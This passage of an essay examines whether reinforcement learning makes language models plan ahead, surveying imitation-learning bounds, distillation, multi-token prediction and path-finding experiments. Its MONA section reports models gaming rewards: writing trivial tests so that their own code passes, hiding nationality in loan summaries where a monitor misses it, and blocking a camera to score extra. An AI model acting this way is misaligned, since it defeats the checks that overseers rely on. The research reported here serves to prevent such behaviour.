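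The conjecture looks more plausible when we compare how much one bad word affects each objective. At a probability of 0.3, *an* adds −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, to the next-token loss. In a text of 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 per token, that is 0.6% of the total, and perfect foresight about the article couldn't reduce the loss by more. With the outcome reward, always writing *an* would raise the mean from 0.565 to 0.95, closing almost nine tenths of the gap to a perfect score.

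Next-token loss also doesn't depend on whether a word matters. If the text has *manages* where the model expected *handles*, the loss may be just as large as for the article, although either verb would do. The outcome reward is the same for both verbs if both lead to good sentences. This difference could matter for a model with limited capacity. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model may learn to plan for articles and not for rhymes because articles affect its loss more and it is too small to learn both. Reinforcement learning changes which skills matter most, and favours planning wherever failing to plan decides the result.

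### Higher reward without a plan

In the same example, a model could get a higher reward without looking ahead. Suppose it learns to write *bookkeeper* more reliably after *a*, and its success rate there rises from 40% to 90%. The mean reward rises to 0.915. The two articles now differ in value by only 0.05, and the push on *an* drops to about 0.01. The model's improved recovery has therefore removed more than nine tenths of the pressure to plan.

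The model may well learn to recover from *a* before it learns to write *an*. If it follows *a* with *bookkeeper* 40% of the time, which always succeeds, and otherwise with a noun that fails, the push on the logit of *bookkeeper* is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.17, compared with 0.12 for *an*. The model often chooses the wrong article, so it gets plenty of practice at recovering.

The model could also avoid choosing an article by rewording the sentence. *Someone who handles financial records is in accounting* needs no article, and if the grader accepts it, training will make this wording more common. Or the model could learn to write *an* after *financial records is* without representing any noun, since the policy gradient rewards the output regardless of how the network produces it. This habit wouldn't carry over to sentences about other professions, so varied training prompts would make it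 less useful than a plan. The same applies to teacher forcing.

If a stricter grader accepted only *an accountant*, the model could not recover after writing *a*, and the push on *an* would rise to 0.2. The pressure to plan is greatest when a model cannot repair an early mistake.

### How errors compound

An older theory, from imitation learning, deals with learners whose actions affect the situations they face later. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the program trains on recordings of the expert and predicts the expert's action in each situation. Next-token training fits this description, with human writers as the experts and words as the actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the weakness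 of this approach. After one mistake, the learner may reach situations unlike any in the recordings, where it makes further mistakes.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth one point, and the learner has a 1% chance of making an error at each step. If an error loses only that step's point, the learner loses one point on average. If the first error ruins that step and every later one, the average loss is about 37 points. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the average loss in the first case, to 2 points, but roughly triples it in the second, to about 114.

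Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind in 2010, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024) restate in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. If a behaviour-cloned learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on the expert's recordings, its total loss is bounded by a quantity of order εT². For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 100 points, the most the learner can lose. Ross and Bagnell also showed that the bound is tight, using an example with only three states. However, the bound describes the worst case, and the loss is smaller on many tasks.

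Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings, then performs the task itself. For each situation the learner got into, the expert says what it would have done. These answers are added to the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. The expert may take some of the actions in the early rounds, but in the version of the algorithm in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the expert's average share must shrink to zero.

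Foster and colleagues give a bound of order μεT for DAgger, where μ is the most points a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If μ is about 1, the bound for our example is 1 point instead of 100. If one wrong action can ruin everything no matter how well the expert continues, μ may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

DAgger trains the learner on its own prefixes but does not assign delayed credit. Ross and Bagnell (2014) illustrate this limitation in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* with a car near the edge of a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert driver equally, so steering over the edge counts the same as a harmless wobble. Other methods, such as SEARN, account for an action's later consequences.

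We can therefore infer less about planning from DAgger's advantage than the conjecture might suggest. DAgger's better bound depends on mistakes being recoverable, while in the accountant example the pressure to plan is greatest when they aren't. DAgger is good at teaching a driver to steer back to the middle of the road. But it teaches a driver to slow down well before a bend only because the expert does so, and teacher forcing would teach this the same way.

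### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

Foster and colleagues then question whether the error of behaviour cloning has to grow quadratically with sequence length. The classical analysis counts the steps at which the learner picks a different action from the expert. Language models are trained on log loss instead, and the log losses over a text add up to the negative log probability of the whole text. Minimising this sum fits the model to the distribution over complete sequences, which changes the bound on the error.

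Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. A learner that copies it follows the same path up to their first disagreement. The chance that they disagree anywhere along the way is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, and no extra factor appears when the learner takes over. If R is now the largest possible total reward, the learner can lose at most R times that chance. Foster and colleagues show that after training on n expert sequences with log loss, the expected loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

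8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length T doesn't appear. With one point per step, R equals T and the loss grows linearly, as it does for DAgger. With a single reward of at most 1 for the finished task, it needn't grow with length at all.

Errors still compound over the steps of a task. Under this result, however, the number of examples a learner needs to make the chance of any error small does not have to increase with the length of the task.

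The bound assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and shares its parameters across steps, as transformers do. If the learner has separate parameters for every step, DAgger can keep an advantage. The bound also assumes an expert who doesn't vary, but human writers do. For a variable expert, the guaranteed loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, and if each step is worth one point, the learner may again need a number of examples that grows with T². With a single outcome reward, the bound still doesn't depend on length.

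Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive imitation method can beat log-loss cloning in general. Applying the analysis to language models, they conclude that when errors accumulate in generated text, the likely causes are the architecture, the data or the optimization, rather than a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. The path-star models fit this description. They failed because training never produced a good predictor of the first node, and the bound assumes a low prediction error.

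Foster and colleagues' experiments support the theory where the task stays the same as it gets longer. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the copies did no worse as the length increased from 50 to 500 steps. The task closest to language, completing a string so that every bracket closes in the right order, did get harder with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert network, which has to be more complex for longer strings, and support this with a measure based on the size of the network's weights. The explanation is reasonable, but the measure is only a rough proxy for complexity. The explanation also suggests that copies may still do worse on longer text with many dependencies, even though T does not appear in the formula.

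Two of their constructed examples bear on the distinction between training on the model's own prefixes and assigning delayed credit. In the first, the expert's opening move follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second move can make up for a bad opening. Plain imitation has to learn the whole pattern. DAgger trains the learner on its own mistakes, so the learner can get the first move wrong and learn to recover with the second, which takes far fewer examples.

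In the second example, the expert also reveals how much reward each available action would lead to. A learner that acts for itself can use these values to reach a perfect result quickly. The values don't help a learner that only studies the expert's recordings, and interaction without the values doesn't help either. This proves that a learner can need both, but Foster and colleagues present such results as a starting point, and both tasks are only two steps long. An outcome reward also provides less information than an expert who knows the value of every action.

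### If the information is already in the data

When a company trains a language model on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on its own answers, scored by the reward model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this process can't create any information about what people prefer, because the reward model is trained only on the comparisons and sampling from the language model adds no human judgements. They prove that under idealized conditions, where the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences, this process and direct training on the comparisons produce the same policy.

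They also doubt the usual argument for letting a learner act, which is that it can learn to recover from its mistakes. A language model can only add tokens, so it isn't obvious that it can recover unless it can backtrack. This objection, if right, weakens one reading of the conjecture, but it seems too strong. A model that has written *a* can't delete it, but it can continue with *bookkeeper*, and in a longer text it can write a correction.

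In practice, training a model on its own output does help. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize posts using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the other. The offline version used human comparisons of summaries. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Both versions had the same starting point, settings and number of training steps. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when they varied the amount of data.

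Among the explanations Swamy and colleagues consider is that the extra samples, though redundant, make it easier to find a good policy, as extra digits make a sudoku easier. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for the online version and saw almost no improvement, which counts against this explanation. The explanation they find least evidence against is a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks it is simpler to recognize a good answer than to produce one. Limited data can therefore be enough to train a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are best according to some simple judge.

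They tested this by removing the gap in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. Two-word summaries should be about as easy to write as to judge, and with these the online advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a particular reference summary appear in the right order. A judge would need to have memorized the references, and a model that had memorized them could write them out. The online version brought no improvement here.

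This explanation is linked to planning because the value of an early token depends on everything that could follow it. A reader judging *an accountant* looks at two words that are already there, while a writer choosing *an* has to consider how the rest of the sentence might go. A next-token policy is therefore often more complicated than a judge of finished text. Swamy and colleagues predict that online training should have a larger advantage on problems that need longer-range planning. They didn't test this, and a larger advantage in reward wouldn't show that the model had formed plans in its activations.

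Their comparison is also between two methods that both have a form of delayed credit, not between teacher forcing and reinforcement learning. Even offline DPO uses a judgement of the whole summary to change the probability of its early words. The online version added fresh text from the model, with labels from the reward model. The information puzzle is less severe for reinforcement learning with a program as grader, because checking a new solution to a mathematics problem can produce information that no example in the training data contained.

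Reinforcement learning can also outperform fine-tuning on human text for reasons that have little to do with foresight. Huang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions cut the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 22.6% to 8.0%, while on-policy training improved its results. The researchers attribute the drop to steps that human authors leave out and a small model can't fill in. A model trained on its own output avoids this problem, whether or not it plans ahead.

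### One score for a long rollout

An outcome reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, no matter how long the rollout is. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Huang and colleagues discard such prompts to save computing time, since the model either has nothing left to learn from them or can't solve them yet.

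Suppose the code samples eight responses per prompt. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, as it would by guessing on a path-star graph with ten arms, all eight fail in 43% of cases. If it succeeds 1% of the time, all eight fail in 92% of cases. A plan that needs several correct steps before it gets any reward is therefore hard to discover this way.

When some responses succeed, the score doesn't show which words contributed to the success. GRPO estimates the advantage once, at the prompt, and applies the same number to every token in the response. In a successful sentence with *a bookkeeper*, the bad article gets as much credit as the noun that made the sentence work despite it, and only an average over many rollouts separates the two.

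A more precise method would stop at the article, sample several continuations after *an* and several after *a*, and compare their scores. Huang and colleagues note that this sampling takes a lot of compute. Training a second network to predict the value of a partial answer takes less, but they report that such predictions are badly biased in reasoning tasks.

The less a word affects the chance of success, the more rollouts the averaging takes. In the accountant example, the choice of article changes that chance by 55 percentage points, so a handful of rollouts is enough to detect the effect. If a choice changes the chance by one point, and the model succeeds about half the time and picks each option equally often, it takes roughly 10,000 rollouts for the noise to shrink to the size of the difference. In a long mathematical solution, most choices of wording change the chance of success by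 less than one point.

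## Methods that supply only part of what reinforcement learning supplies

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on prefixes it wrote itself and also credits its earlier tokens for later results. Because it does both at once, comparing it with teacher forcing can't show which of the two would encourage planning. Several other methods do only one of these things, do them for only part of what the model writes, or do neither and change the prediction target instead.

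| Method | Whose prefixes | Source of the signal | Do later results change earlier choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | The data's | The true next token | No |
| Scheduled sampling | A mixture | The true next token | No |
| Multi-token prediction | The data's | The next few true tokens | No |
| On-policy distillation | The model's | A stronger model's probability for each token | No, if the discount is zero |
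| Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP | The data's for the text, the model's within a thought | The true next token | Only within a thought |
| MONA | The model's | A score for each step, with a forecast of its usefulness | Only within a step |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward | The model's | One score per rollout | Yes |

These methods were not designed to test Hanna and Ameisen's conjecture. Most of the published results are accuracy scores, which can rise for many reasons besides planning.

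### Letting the model's own words into the prefix

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to prepare networks for their own mistakes. Before each prediction in training, the network gets the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise gets the one it has just produced. This probability starts high, because an untrained network produces nonsense, and falls as training goes on. The target is always the next token of the human text.

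In the accountant sentence, if the network samples *a* where the text has *an*, its fixed next target is still *accountant*, so it learns to write *a accountant* instead of recovering with *bookkeeper*. DAgger avoids this by getting a new target from the expert. The bad noun also doesn't make *a* less likely, because Bengio and colleagues passed no gradient back through the sampled choice. They left that for future work.

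The method did improve image captions. Their score on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, rose from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that always continued from its own words during training scored only 11.2. A control in which Bengio and colleagues replaced true words with random ones from the vocabulary scored 29.2. On CIDEr, another overlap measure, ordinary training scored 89.5, the random-word control 90.9 and the method 92.1. More than half of the CIDEr gain therefore came simply from disturbing the prefix.

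In a second task, turning sentences into parse trees, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1. Because the training set had only 40,000 sentences, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the method had reduced overfitting or taught the network to cope with its own errors. These results are modest evidence that training a network on its own prefixes makes it more robust. They are not evidence of planning, because a network can learn to rely less on the previous word without preparing for later ones.

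### A judgement on every word

On-policy distillation goes further, because the student model writes the whole text and the target fits what it has written. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the student's rollout and assigns a probability to each token in it. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the advantage of a token is

log p(token | prefix) under the teacher − log p(token | prefix) under the student

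Suppose the student gives *an* 30% and *a* 70%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. If the student writes *an*, that token scores ln(0.9/0.3), about +1.1. If it writes *a*, the token scores ln(0.1/0.7), about −1.9. If the student then continues with *bookkeeper*, the noun may get no penalty, because the teacher gives it a high probability after *a*.

The same thing happens over longer stretches. Thinking Machines give an example in which a student treats a trick question as arithmetic. The question is about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The teacher penalizes the words that begin the misguided lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from everything before it.

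A discount factor sets how much later rewards count towards an earlier choice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). Thinking Machines use a discount factor of zero, so the student learns each token "with no consideration for future tokens" and earlier choices get no delayed credit. They concede in a side note that a higher discount factor would be more correct mathematically. An early token determines which prefixes come later, and so how much the student and teacher will disagree there. But they found that discount factors above zero did not improve performance in practice.

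That side note is the closest thing to a test of delayed credit at the level of single words, and it counts against the idea that delayed credit is necessary. However, it includes no figures, and the result is hard to interpret because a teacher that has anticipated *accountant* already prefers *an*. The teacher's probability for the article therefore contains the foresight that delayed credit would otherwise have to supply.

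On-policy distillation works well on mathematics. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from a reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. Thinking Machines also cites the Qwen team's comparison of the two methods from the same starting point, in which reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800.

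The method appears to use little computing power partly because the figure leaves out training the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach the original base model. The student matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines conclude that most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a good strategy, which another model can then copy quickly. If some of those strategies involve planning, a model could acquire them without receiving delayed credit itself.

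Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much the student's own prefixes and the teacher's reinforcement learning each contribute. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B and their teacher an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with an outcome reward. The student first practised on the teacher's answers, then on its own answers with the teacher's token-by-token judgement. They left out one part at a time:

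| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| Without practice on the teacher's answers | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| Without practice on its own answers | 76.0 | 22.4 |
| Without reinforcement learning for the teacher | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| GRPO directly on the student | 75.9 | 19.8 |

Training the student on its own answers added 3.3 points on MATH, and training the teacher with reinforcement learning added 7.8. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, the gains were 2.1 and 5.8 points. The gain from the teacher's training isn't all due to the outcome reward. Sang and colleagues also trained a teacher on the labelled problems with SFT, and its students scored between those of the untrained teacher and those of the teacher trained with reinforcement learning.

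The student that learned only by imitating a fixed set of the teacher's answers did at least as well as the student trained directly with GRPO. So a small model can learn as much from teacher forcing on text by a model trained with delayed credit as from being trained with delayed credit itself, at least on mathematics problems with written solutions. Sang and colleagues did not look for plans inside the models.

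### Several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the true prefixes and involves no rollouts. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, put several output heads on top of one shared network. At each position, one head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on up to n tokens ahead. The loss adds up all their errors:

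−Σₜ Σᵢ log pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

With two heads, a model that has read *financial records is* has to predict both *an* and *accountant* before seeing either. Training the extra head directly rewards the shared network for representing the noun at *is*, and the head that predicts the article can use that representation too. After training, developers can discard the extra head and generate text with the shared network and the remaining head.

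Training a model to predict several future tokens at once should in principle favour latent planning, but the main results concern programming. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code, with an extra output head for each additional token predicted. They removed layers from the shared network to keep the compared models the same size. On HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% and 17% more problems respectively than its next-token counterpart. The smallest models did worse with the extra heads.

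The gains were also uneven. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of code scored 33.8% on MBPP when trained to predict four tokens at once, compared with 30.0% when trained to predict one. After a trillion tokens, the gap had narrowed to 2.4 points on MBPP and disappeared on HumanEval. On ordinary language, predicting two tokens did not improve results on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four made them slightly worse. On school mathematics, two-token prediction did better than one-token prediction after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion.

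Gloeckle and colleagues argue that teacher forcing leads models to learn local patterns and neglect hard decisions. Their programming results are consistent with that, but also with simpler explanations. For instance, in children's stories with invented two-token names, small models with an extra head were much better at completing a name they had already seen. This task involves copying rather than planning, and the advantage disappeared at about 100 million parameters.

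The evidence for planning is clearer on small graphs like Bachmann and Nagarajan's. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives an example with the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, where the model must find the path from 3 to 0, which is 3, 6, 0. When a two-layer transformer trained with two-token prediction was about to write 6, its first layer attended sharply to the goal, 0. A transformer trained only to predict the next token showed no such pattern.

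The extra target may explain the difference. While choosing the middle node, the model also has to predict the node after it, which is the goal and is given in the question. Learning to copy the goal is easy, and the model then needs only one more look-up to find which node leads there. The easy prediction may therefore provide the first step of the hard one, help that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models lacked. The attention pattern also appeared in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes. However, it shows only where the model attends, which does not meet the causal test in Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

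*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) also studies path-finding, and likewise attributes the method's promise to the richer training signal. A possible weakness, suggested by *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), is that models trained to predict a few tokens ahead may store only what is useful over that distance. That paper proposes training a model to predict its own next hidden state instead. This method did best in probes for tokens up to 20 positions ahead, although a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

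### Thoughts sampled, text fixed

Two recent methods apply reinforcement learning to ordinary text without letting the model write any of that text. In one, Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a chain of thought at a chosen position in a document and then predicts how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the true continuation and 0 if not. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO reinforces the thoughts that led to correct predictions. The text before the next training position is always the true text, whatever the model predicted.

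Within a thought, the model continues from its own words and gets delayed credit for them. After *financial records is*, a useful thought might consider a few professions, settle on *accountant* and conclude that the article must be *an*. The reward would depend on a single token, *an*, and a correct prediction would reinforce the whole written plan, although the model never writes the noun into the sentence.

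Dong and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason in writing and trained it on mathematical texts, at positions where a smaller model was uncertain. On the hardest positions, the trained model predicted 23.75% of tokens correctly after thinking, compared with 20.43% for the original model without thinking. The original model got only 1.41% when it had to think first, so part of the training probably went into learning an unfamiliar task. After further reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, the trained model scored 58.3% and the original 52.7%.

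They also report that the thoughts contained far more language expressing hypotheses than the original model's solutions to mathematics problems. But they counted phrases such as "probably" and "something like", which anyone guessing the next word of a text is likely to use, so the comparison shows little about whether the model looked further ahead.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one:

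log p(true next token | text, thought) − log p̄(true next token | text)

Here p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model, used to predict without thinking. If a thought raises the probability of *an* from 20% to 90%, its reward is ln 4.5, or about 1.5. The update adjusts only the probabilities of the words in the thought. In principle the method could run at every token, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues picked one random position per document.

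Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.3% on a set of mathematics and science tests. Ordinary pre-training on the same text raised this to 30.9%, and RLP raised it to 36.0%. After all three versions went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning, they scored 39.3%, 39.9% and 42.5%. RLP's lead over ordinary pre-training therefore fell from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding.

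Neither method separates the two ingredients, because the model generates a thought from its own earlier tokens and also receives credit for it later. They matter to the conjecture because a model can be rewarded for thinking about a noun without having to continue from a poorly chosen article. Correctly predicting someone else's text can provide enough reward, provided the model can think before it predicts.

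### Cutting the credit between steps

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) comes closest to removing only delayed credit from reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They were concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early step looks harmless and leads to reward only later.

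In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action at step i that maximizes

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each step (leaving out any discount). Under MONA it maximizes only

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to. The model still acts on-policy, so each step starts from whatever it did in the step before.

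Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the main comparison, both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps could reinforce earlier steps.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model earned a reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for making them thorough. It also earned a reward when its program passed those tests, minus a small penalty for the program's length. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on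 a separate set of good tests.

The second environment used artificial loan applications. The model summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit, even though a monitor found no mention of nationality in the summaries. Changing only the nationality changed the model's decisions, so the summaries must have encoded it in a way the monitor missed. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

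They also checked whether the model's two steps had adapted to each other by giving its summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and comparing the copy's decisions with the model's. Early in ordinary training the copy did nearly as well as the model, but the model's advantage grew later. By then the model was apparently writing summaries that it could interpret better than other models could, the clearest case in these experiments of an early choice made to suit a later one.

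The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole was worth one point, but a camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to push one box in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues increased the number of steps over which rewards counted, the agents blocked the camera more often.

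In a further experiment in the grid, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. Without the later reward, training no longer reinforced setting up the trick. This result rules out the possibility that MONA worked only because its agents never came across the trick.

In another experiment in the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the result a frozen model got by finishing the task from the summary. Disguised references to nationality reappeared, even though training still optimized each step only for its immediate reward, because that reward now depended on the step's later consequences.

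Delayed credit did not always produce a multi-step strategy. Farquhar and colleagues also built a series of auctions in which two models could have gained by taking turns winning at a low price. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning explored this kind of cooperation but settled on competitive bidding, as did those trained with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the training setup and left the auctions out of their main results.

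How much MONA reduces performance depends on how good the overseer's estimates are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfect estimate would let a MONA agent act as well as possible over the whole task. In the grid, an agent that looked only one step ahead and had no estimate failed to solve the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the original result from the published data, then reports small trial runs in which a trained classifier supplied the approval. Those agents never blocked the camera, but they lost much of their ability to do the task.

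### What the methods have in common

The MONA experiments are good evidence that delayed credit shapes early choices to suit later ones. They are indirect evidence for the conjecture about articles and nouns, because a step in MONA is a whole turn, which could run to 4,096 tokens in the programming environment. Within that turn, a late word could still change the probability of an early one. Farquhar and colleagues also studied behaviour and did not look for plans in the activations. A model could write trivial tests out of habit, without representing the program it would write next.

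The evidence that training a model on its own prefixes encourages planning is weaker. Scheduled sampling and Sang and colleagues' experiment suggest that this training improves a model's results, but neither links the improvement to looking ahead. Multi-token prediction appears to encourage look-ahead on small graphs without own prefixes or delayed credit, so those two features can't be the only sources of pressure to plan.

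In each of these cases where an early choice improved without delayed credit, something else supplied information about the future at the point of that choice: an extra prediction target, a teacher that had already learned what works, or an overseer's forecast. All of these require the good continuation to exist already, in the data or in somebody's judgement, whereas delayed credit can reinforce a plan that nobody knew beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, and MONA would have been unlikely to teach it.

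## Planning in small networks trained under controlled conditions

A model has to produce a new plan in a rollout before delayed credit can reinforce it. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the advantage of reinforcement learning to this search for new solutions. If they are right, a model trained on its own output may plan better because it gets new data, not because it faces the consequences of its mistakes.

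### A map that the network has to remember

The network has to find a path through a directed graph with 100 nodes, in which each possible connection exists with probability 0.15. Unlike in the path-star task, the graph never changes and never appears in the prompt, so the network has to store it in its weights. The prompt contains only a start node and a goal node, and the network writes a path from one to the other, node by node. Any valid path counts as correct.

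Wang and colleagues used a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They took about 20% of the node pairs connected by a path, generated ten random paths for each pair, and trained the model on these paths with teacher forcing. They call this stage supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though the model had no earlier training. They then trained copies of the model further, either on the same paths or with reinforcement learning on the same pairs, and tested them on the remaining pairs.

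A good next node has to meet two conditions: the current node must connect to it, and some path must lead from it to the goal. The network attended mostly to the goal and had direct access to the current node, so Wang and colleagues assume that its prediction depends on those two nodes alone. They prove that the lowest possible teacher-forcing loss then requires

p(k | goal i, current node j) = N(i, j, k) / Σ N(i, j, k′), summed over all k′

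where N(i, j, k) is the number of times k follows j in training paths to goal i.

Suppose ten training paths to node 40 pass through node 12, and seven of them continue to node 20 and three to node 31. When the target is node 40, the trained network will follow node 12 with node 20 with probability 70% and with node 31 with probability 30%. If no training path to node 40 passes through node 12, the loss doesn't constrain the prediction there. The data may still contain a path from 12 to 20 and another from 20 to 40, which together make a route from 12 to 40, but training doesn't reward joining them because that wouldn't lower the loss.

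Wang and colleagues describe this as SFT memorizing which nodes occur together, but the theorem establishes only what minimizing the loss requires. A network that shares its weights across many pairs may generalize beyond that, and earlier work by some of the same researchers found that such networks do learn part of the graph's structure. The gap also isn't specific to SFT, because no training method directly constrains predictions for situations absent from its data.

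### The same loss on different paths

Wang and colleagues prove that, for their network, the policy gradient has the same loss as SFT on the network's own correct paths when the reward is 0 or 1 and nothing is subtracted from it. Failed paths therefore add nothing to the loss and are not directly penalized, but the network still improves.

SFT repeatedly trains the network on the same ten paths for each pair, while in reinforcement learning the network samples new paths and trains on the correct ones. These new paths contain combinations of goal and current node that the original paths lacked, which fills some of the gaps in the counts. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this exploration.

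Test accuracy appears only as curves, without exact figures, but the trends are clear. Accuracy on new pairs fell steadily with more SFT on the old paths and rose with policy gradient training. Policy gradient training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, after which accuracy on new pairs began to fall.

This complicates Hanna and Ameisen's conjecture, which attributes the pressure to plan to the consequences of planning badly. The network in this experiment might have gained as much from teacher forcing on a steady supply of new random paths. Wang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT on old paths, so they can't tell how much it matters that the network found the new paths itself.

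Delayed credit still plays a part, because only paths that reach the goal enter the loss. Suppose the network chooses equally often between two next nodes, and then reaches the goal 90% of the time from one and 30% of the time from the other. The better node appears in 75% of the correct paths, so training on those paths raises its probability from 50% towards 75%. The early choice changes because of what happens later, even though failed paths contribute nothing to the loss. The theorem therefore counts only against the idea that a network learns directly from its failures.

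The task may also involve little planning, since the goal is already in the prompt. A network that has stored which nodes connect and which nodes lead to the goal can look up each step without representing any later node on the path. Success on new pairs therefore doesn't show that the network plans forward or backward in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

### How alternatives disappear

Policy gradient training gradually reduced the variety of the network's answers. Suppose two next nodes both lead to the goal, and the network chooses each half the time. In one batch it happens to choose the first node six times out of ten. Training on that batch makes the first node slightly more likely, and the next batch starts from the new probabilities. On average the changes cancel out, but nothing brings the network back to an even split, so random changes accumulate and move it towards always choosing one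 of the two nodes.

Wang and colleagues prove that once the network has stopped making mistakes, its expected distance from an even split over the valid nodes never shrinks. In their experiment, the network eventually produced only one path for each pair, even when they sampled 100 answers. They link this loss of variety to the later decline in accuracy on new pairs.

A common remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's probabilities close to those it had before reinforcement learning. Training with the penalty settles where

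q(k) ∝ q₀(k) · exp(s(k)/λ)

for every node k that the network still chooses. Here q₀ is the starting model's probability, s(k) is the chance that the choice leads to a valid path, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a large λ, a valid node that the starting model rarely chose stays rare. The penalty preserved variety in the experiments but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues included pairs that the network had not seen during SFT. Without a penalty, the network learned these pairs well but kept forgetting pairs from the first stage that reinforcement learning didn't revisit. A very light penalty (λ = 0.0001) gave the best balance.

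### Learning the value of each step

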